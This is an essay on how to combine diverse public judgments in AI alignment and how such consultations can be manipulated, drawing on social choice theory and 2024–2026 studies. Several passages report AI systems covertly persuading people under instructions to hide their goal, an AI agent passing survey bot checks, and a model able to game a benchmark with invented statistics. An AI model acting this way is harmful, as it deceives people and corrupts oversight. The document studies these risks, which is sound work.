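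*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose deliberately how to combine people's conflicting judgments. A developer would ask a jury, rather than one person, to rank the responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings with an explicit aggregation rule before training. Another version would predict the ratings of a representative population and combine those. Outsiders could then see the rule and object to it.

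However, the developer can't use social choice theory to determine which rule is correct. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 rankings, shown here with the chatbot's options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Decline | Both sides | State a view |
| 4 | Decline | State a view | Both sides |
| 9 | Both sides | State a view | Decline |
| 4 | State a view | Decline | Both sides |
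| 2 | State a view | Both sides | Decline |

Under a Borda count, stating a view wins with 25 points, against 24 for "both sides" and 20 for declining. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, so declining wins by 12 to 11. The rankings also contain a majority cycle. A third method, ranked pairs, breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, and "both sides" wins. The three methods produce different winners even though 19 of the 23 rankings fit a single ordering, a closer fit than any of the thirteen real issues reached after deliberation.

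The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such trouble is unavoidable. He studied rules for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he set conditions for them. A rule must produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions copy one person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants.

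Collective alignment is still possible under the theorem, but a developer must give up one of the demands, usually the last. Without that demand, an extra option can reverse the order of the other two, as happened in the paraphrase example. When preferences are single-peaked, the developer can give up the first demand instead, since the rule no longer has to handle every possible set of rankings. A separate theorem shows that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

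Some of the limits come from the training data and software. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the learned scores can rank one response above another even when everyone preferred the second. This can happen because one formula scores all the responses, and fitting other comparisons better may outweigh getting the unanimous pair right. They also explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a public that barely cares from one split evenly between strong opposing feelings. Two comparisons per person can, under fairly mild assumptions, and the extra question would be well worth asking on a subject like abortion.

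### Letting users choose

Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to friends choosing a restaurant. If the friends disagree strongly, they can eat in different places. Similarly, an AI company can offer several defaults or train separate models for different groups.

Many disputes about chatbots disappear when users can choose. Someone who prefers short, blunt answers does no harm to someone who likes long, gentle ones, so they don't need to vote on it. Choice also looks attractive for statements B and C. Under majority rule, 600 people get an outcome they approve of. If each user could choose whether the model gives its view, between 780 and 1,000 people could have a setting they approve of for themselves.

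This calculation assumes that people were voting only about their own conversations. Some supporters of B may not care what their own chatbot does, because they would ignore its opinion anyway. They may instead object to the company's influence on other voters, and a private "off" switch does not address that objection.

A common rule is needed when a setting affects people who did not choose it, because letting the user choose means deciding against them. The father who asks OpenAI's model to change his vote might choose tailored persuasion for himself, but the election result affects other people too. A manager who wants help to avoid hiring women would choose a model that never objects. Someone wearing AI glasses can't consent to recording on behalf of everyone else on the train.

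Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate models can divide people unnecessarily, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. A government that uses one system to serve all its citizens also can't easily split it into versions for people with different opinions.

It also matters whether users choose for themselves how the model treats them. A user who turns on frank opinions knows what she has asked for, but some personalisation methods infer each user's preferences from a handful of earlier choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. An opponent of abortion, for example, might hear only arguments against it without having asked for that. A company could reasonably let users decide whether to hear the model's view while requiring the same factual accuracy for everyone, as statement A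 does.

Even then, the company has to decide which options to offer and how the model should behave before a user has chosen. It could set the default to the median or majority view, or ask each user the first time the subject comes up.

To find out whether letting users choose would settle the dispute, a consultation should ask people both what they want from their own chatbot and what they would allow chatbots to do for other users. If 500 of the 600 people who approved of B would let other users turn opinions on, the company has strong support for making opinions a setting. If only 50 would, most of B's supporters want a rule for everyone, and a setting would settle the dispute in the other side's favor.

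## Who could manipulate the result, and what protects against it?

Even a consultation that asks the right questions can mislead if someone interferes with it. The organiser, the participants, outsiders who want to get in, and whoever controls the AI systems could all do this. The organiser's influence is the best documented, because even an honest organiser has to choose a question, a briefing and a panel of experts. Most of the evidence about the others comes from experiments and other online settings, and only a few cases come from real consultations.

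### The organiser writes the question

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Hendrix (2026) points out in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that each poll worded the question differently. Dates and samples may explain part of the difference, but an organiser who could choose among the five questions could report either a modest majority or a large one without falsifying anything.

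The organiser can also choose which proposal to ask about. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Both results could appear under the headline "Americans want rules for AI". For the abortion question, a company could describe the same behaviour in two ways, asking whether a model should "answer honestly when a user asks for its view" or whether it should "give its opinion on abortion to millions of voters".

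Deliberation gives people time to notice a loaded question, but the organiser could still steer the result, because it usually supplies the briefing and invites the experts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody who chooses what goes into a briefing has "a view from nowhere". The usual safeguard is an advisory board whose members have opposing interests, and it protects participants better if each side picks its own representatives. Participants could also call extra witnesses when they think something is missing.

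A company could also publish its questionnaire, briefing and rule for combining votes before the first session, much as researchers preregister an experiment. Three reasonable voting rules can produce three different winners from the same 23 rankings, so a company that picks its rule after seeing the votes may in effect be picking the winner.

### The organiser can ignore the answer

Even a well-run consultation may change nothing if the company is free to discard the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for describing how much power an organisation has handed over. The last column below adds what the company would still control at each level.

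| Level | What the public process does | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets | The question, the timing and the use of the answer |
| L2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The question, the timing and a limited veto |
| L3 | Writes a binding rule, provided it is feasible and within the remit | The question and the timing |
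| L4 | Makes binding rules, and starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model | The subject area and the condition, both set in advance |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run, under a system of checks and balances | Which subject areas to hand over |

Ovadya and colleagues tentatively place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. They report that Anthropic used the public's whole list to train the research model and one clause from it to train a model it released. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. Meta's Community Forums are also at L1, because they only inform the company's decisions. OpenAI's 2025 study seems to belong there too, since staff reviewed every proposed change.

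A process can reach a high level without putting the public in charge. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions on whether individual posts should stay up, so it reaches L4 on those cases. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, and the board's broader policy opinions are only advice.

Even a binding process lets the company choose a trivial question. At L3, Meta or OpenAI could promise to obey a mini-public on how cheerful its chatbot should sound and never ask about political persuasion. Protection against this starts at L4, where a company commits in advance to what it will ask about and what event will trigger the process, such as a new panel on political answers before each major model release.

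Binding power also gives people more reason to manipulate a process. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess a process's quality separately from its power. Their measures of quality include whether participants are informed and representative, and whether the process can withstand strategic behaviour. They warn that giving more power to a weak process can commit an organisation to a bad decision. This is a fair reason for a company to start at L1, but not to stay there after several successful forums.

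Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that the profit model helps explain why so little of this work has been put into practice, even though many people in the field sincerely believe in it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. It chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes. She also criticises Anthropic for having a small internal team write its 2026 constitution, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

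### An assembly that the labs don't run

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI labs and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They address how fast companies should develop more powerful AI, which is a different question from how a chatbot should behave.

Landemore and Tang compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have the stag, but will leave to catch a hare alone if he doubts that the others will stay. On this view, companies and governments need assurance that their rivals are slowing down too. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore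 and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if they are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds.

The same reasoning applies to a behaviour specification. If OpenAI convened a panel on political bias, people who already thought ChatGPT was biased would have little reason to trust the company's choice of experts. They might trust a panel that someone else funded and organised.

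Even an independent assembly needs someone to fund it, select its members by lottery and write the briefing. Control of the agenda then passes to that body, which could have its own aims. The assembly would also need a way to make companies act on its decisions. Austin makes a similar point about a safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. They modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, but FINRA works because a government agency oversees it, and the AI body has no such oversight. An assembly that governments don't control may still need them to enforce its decisions.

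Landemore's other plan, published a month earlier, accepts more company involvement in exchange for speed. AI companies would first consult the public worldwide through their own chatbots and produce a draft within months. People would then revise it in online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which she suggests the United Nations convene. The companies whose discretion she criticises would produce the draft, and later participants might find it hard to move far from it. The plan would be fairer if the later assemblies set their own questions before reading the draft.

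### Participants can exaggerate

Participants have less power than organisers, but an average can give one of them a lot of influence. Suppose nine people rate the criterion "the model should give its own view when asked" from −10 to 10, the scale OpenAI used in CoVal. Five people rate it −2 and four rate it 2. The mean is

(5 × −2 + 4 × 2) / 9 = −0.22,

so the group is slightly against. If one of the four now says 10, the mean becomes

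(5 × −2 + 3 × 2 + 10) / 9 = 0.67,

and the group appears to be in favour. One of the five could respond with −10, which would bring the mean back to −0.22. The ratings would then show two people with passionate views, although neither has one.

The median is the fifth of the nine ratings when they are sorted. It starts at −2 and stays there however high the four supporters rate. One of the five opponents could raise it by giving a rating above −2, but that would move the result away from what that person wants. With a median, participants therefore have no reason to exaggerate their ratings on a single criterion.

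For the same reason, the median gives no extra weight to sincere strong feelings. If the person who said 10 meant it, perhaps because refusals had left her without help in an emergency, her rating would count no more than a mild 2. An organiser who uses the median should also ask for reasons and look at strong minority ratings separately.

The median also does not protect against extra participants. If two fake people join and both rate the criterion 2, six of the eleven ratings are 2, so the median becomes 2. It does not help either if the organiser chose a slanted criterion, or if someone persuaded one of the five to change sides.

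Some evidence suggests that people behave strategically in real forums, such as the climate sceptics who left when they saw that they would not get their way. The risk that people will exaggerate their ratings in AI consultations is mainly inferred from the arithmetic used to combine them. Most participants in a survey like CoVal don't know how the researchers will combine their answers, so they may have little idea how to exploit the method. That could change if a company regularly turned ratings into policy and campaigners had time to learn its method.

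### Fake and coordinated participants

An online consultation can also count fake participants. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI agent could complete online surveys while passing nearly all the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. His experiment can't show how common such fake answers are in real surveys.

Evidence from other settings suggests that some people would try to manipulate the result. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Others have used it to produce content in many languages for influence operations. Employers have much more reason to check applicants than survey companies have to check participants who earn a few dollars.

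The closest documented problem to manipulation in an AI consultation is the spam in the pilots for Collective Constitutional AI. People who submit spam may only want the payment, but their answers can still distort a result.

How much damage fake participants can do depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier Polis example, 88 per cent of 1,000 people approved of statement A, that the model should get the facts about abortion law right. Suppose 100 fake accounts join and all vote against it. Overall approval falls only to 880 out of 1,100, or 80 per cent. But if the software treats the fake accounts as a third opinion group, its estimate of their approval is 1/102, and the score falls from 0.765 to

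0.90 × 0.85 × (1/102) = 0.0075.

The formula lets a small minority block a statement, so a small group of fake accounts can block one too. A company that uses group scores therefore needs stronger checks on who takes part than one that counts a simple majority.

Random selection helps because the organiser decides whom to invite. Someone who creates 100 accounts can't put them all into a sample drawn from a list of home addresses. The protection is much weaker if the organiser draws the sample from an online panel that anyone can join, even if that sample matches the population by age and sex.

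Identity checks can stop one person from taking part many times, but they can't show that the person wrote the answers, since a real participant can have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. They may also discourage people who don't want to give an AI company their documents, and those people probably have distinctive opinions about AI. It would be better for an independent organisation to check identities and keep them separate from the answers.

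In-person meetings are the strongest protection, because participants have to turn up and speak for themselves, but they are expensive and exclude some people who can't travel. A company that wants thousands of participants could hold a small in-person meeting alongside a large online consultation and ask both groups the same questions at the start. A big difference between the groups' answers would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove fraud, because different people may accept each invitation.

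Coordination between real people is harder to classify. A campaign group that asks its members to vote in a public consultation is taking part in normal politics. The company misleads people only if it reports the result as public opinion. The company should say how participants in an open consultation heard about it, and should not present percentages as if they came from a random sample.

People who dislike a result may also blame it on fake accounts when there were none. Ovadya and colleagues say a robust process must also withstand false claims of manipulation. A record that outsiders can check, such as anonymised votes and an independent report on who was invited, helps against both real fraud and false claims of it.

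### AI systems can change people's minds

An AI system that explains the issue or helps participants discuss it may also change their opinions. The best evidence of how much comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the paper's experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

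The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary people moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to a charity as professional canvassers did.

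The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This fits the earlier finding that agents with longer messages had more influence on a group's budget. A consultation could easily impose a similar limit, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

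Accuracy mattered surprisingly little for persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. So a consultation can't rely on participants to catch a model's mistakes, and someone else has to check what the model tells them.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for public opinion in general, but less so for a consultation, which usually asks its final questions right after the discussion, when any such effect would be near its peak. As with the Dallas results, a rule based on those answers could stay in force after people no longer hold the opinions they gave.

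### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
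- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

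In a consultation, however, participants have agreed to discuss a political subject for an hour or a weekend, so a slanted mediator wouldn't have to wait for it to come up. The 21-point result may therefore be the better guide to what is possible, although a mediator that openly argued for one side would be easy to spot. Neither condition tested a mediator that was covertly slanted throughout a long discussion of one issue.

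Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence yet that the large persuasive effects found in studies carry over to the real world. The danger of AI persuasion in consultations is also mostly inferred, and the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly showed no sign of it.

A model could also distort a result without anyone intending it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the answers of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A company that used such a model to combine opinions from around the world might lose some of the differences it set out to find.

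### Does it help to warn people?

Telling people they are talking to an AI does very little to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone knew it was an AI anyway. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

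General warnings may work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, of 3,208 people in total, in which a short warning about AI persuasion made people less susceptible to it.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, was about as effective as one told to persuade. Only an AI that had to argue without evidence did much worse. A company that tells its mediator to be neutral and informative could therefore still shift opinion considerably, in a direction that depends partly on which facts the model selects.

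Participants may also challenge an AI's arguments too little. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone chatted with a language model but some people believed it was a human. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and other researchers have found that it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Still, these findings are a reason to have people discuss the issue with one another after an AI has explained it.

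A company should publish the instructions it gives its mediator, but participants would have to trust that they are complete. It could also test the mediator by randomly assigning some groups to a human moderator and others to the AI. If support for declining to answer rose by 4 points with human moderators and 15 with the AI, the company would need to explain the extra 11 points. Using two models from different companies would be a further check, because models differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

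### Can a benchmark separate good influence from bad?

An AI can change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. We can't tell which of the two occurred just from a change in someone's rating.

Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench, which compares chatbot conversations with Deliberative Polls, to provide a standard for judging chatbots' influence that people could accept without agreeing on which opinions are right. They argue that Deliberative Polls change minds legitimately, through balanced information and opposing views. If a chatbot moves people's opinions in similar directions, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy too.

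Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but not in the control group, so talking to a chatbot about travel was not enough to produce this shift. None of the six models was instructed to persuade, which may be why their effects were similar, unlike those of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

A model's effects on opinion can correlate perfectly with those of a Deliberative Poll even if the model pushes people in a particular direction. Suppose that support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 in a Deliberative Poll and by +3, +2 and +1 after conversations with a model. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the model has raised support for every proposal, including the one that deliberation made less popular. A useful test would compare the size and direction of each change as well as the correlation.

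A model could also score well on DeliberationBench by deceiving people, for example by inventing statistics that happened to move opinion the same way as a balanced briefing. This is a serious gap, given how little accuracy mattered in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would need to check the facts in the conversations as well as the changes in opinion.

Any bias in the original polls also biases the standard. More than half of the proposals come from Meta's forum on chatbots. If that forum's briefing favoured the industry's view, a model that favoured it too would appear to be a good influence. A model's answers may also differ from a poll's results because the model has newer or better information, which is quite likely on a subject that changes as fast as AI.

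Hewitt and colleagues recognise several of these problems. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they suggest investigating large differences one by one, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model. Used this way, DeliberationBench could help an organiser spot a mediator that needs a closer look, but a good score wouldn't show that the mediator is safe to use.
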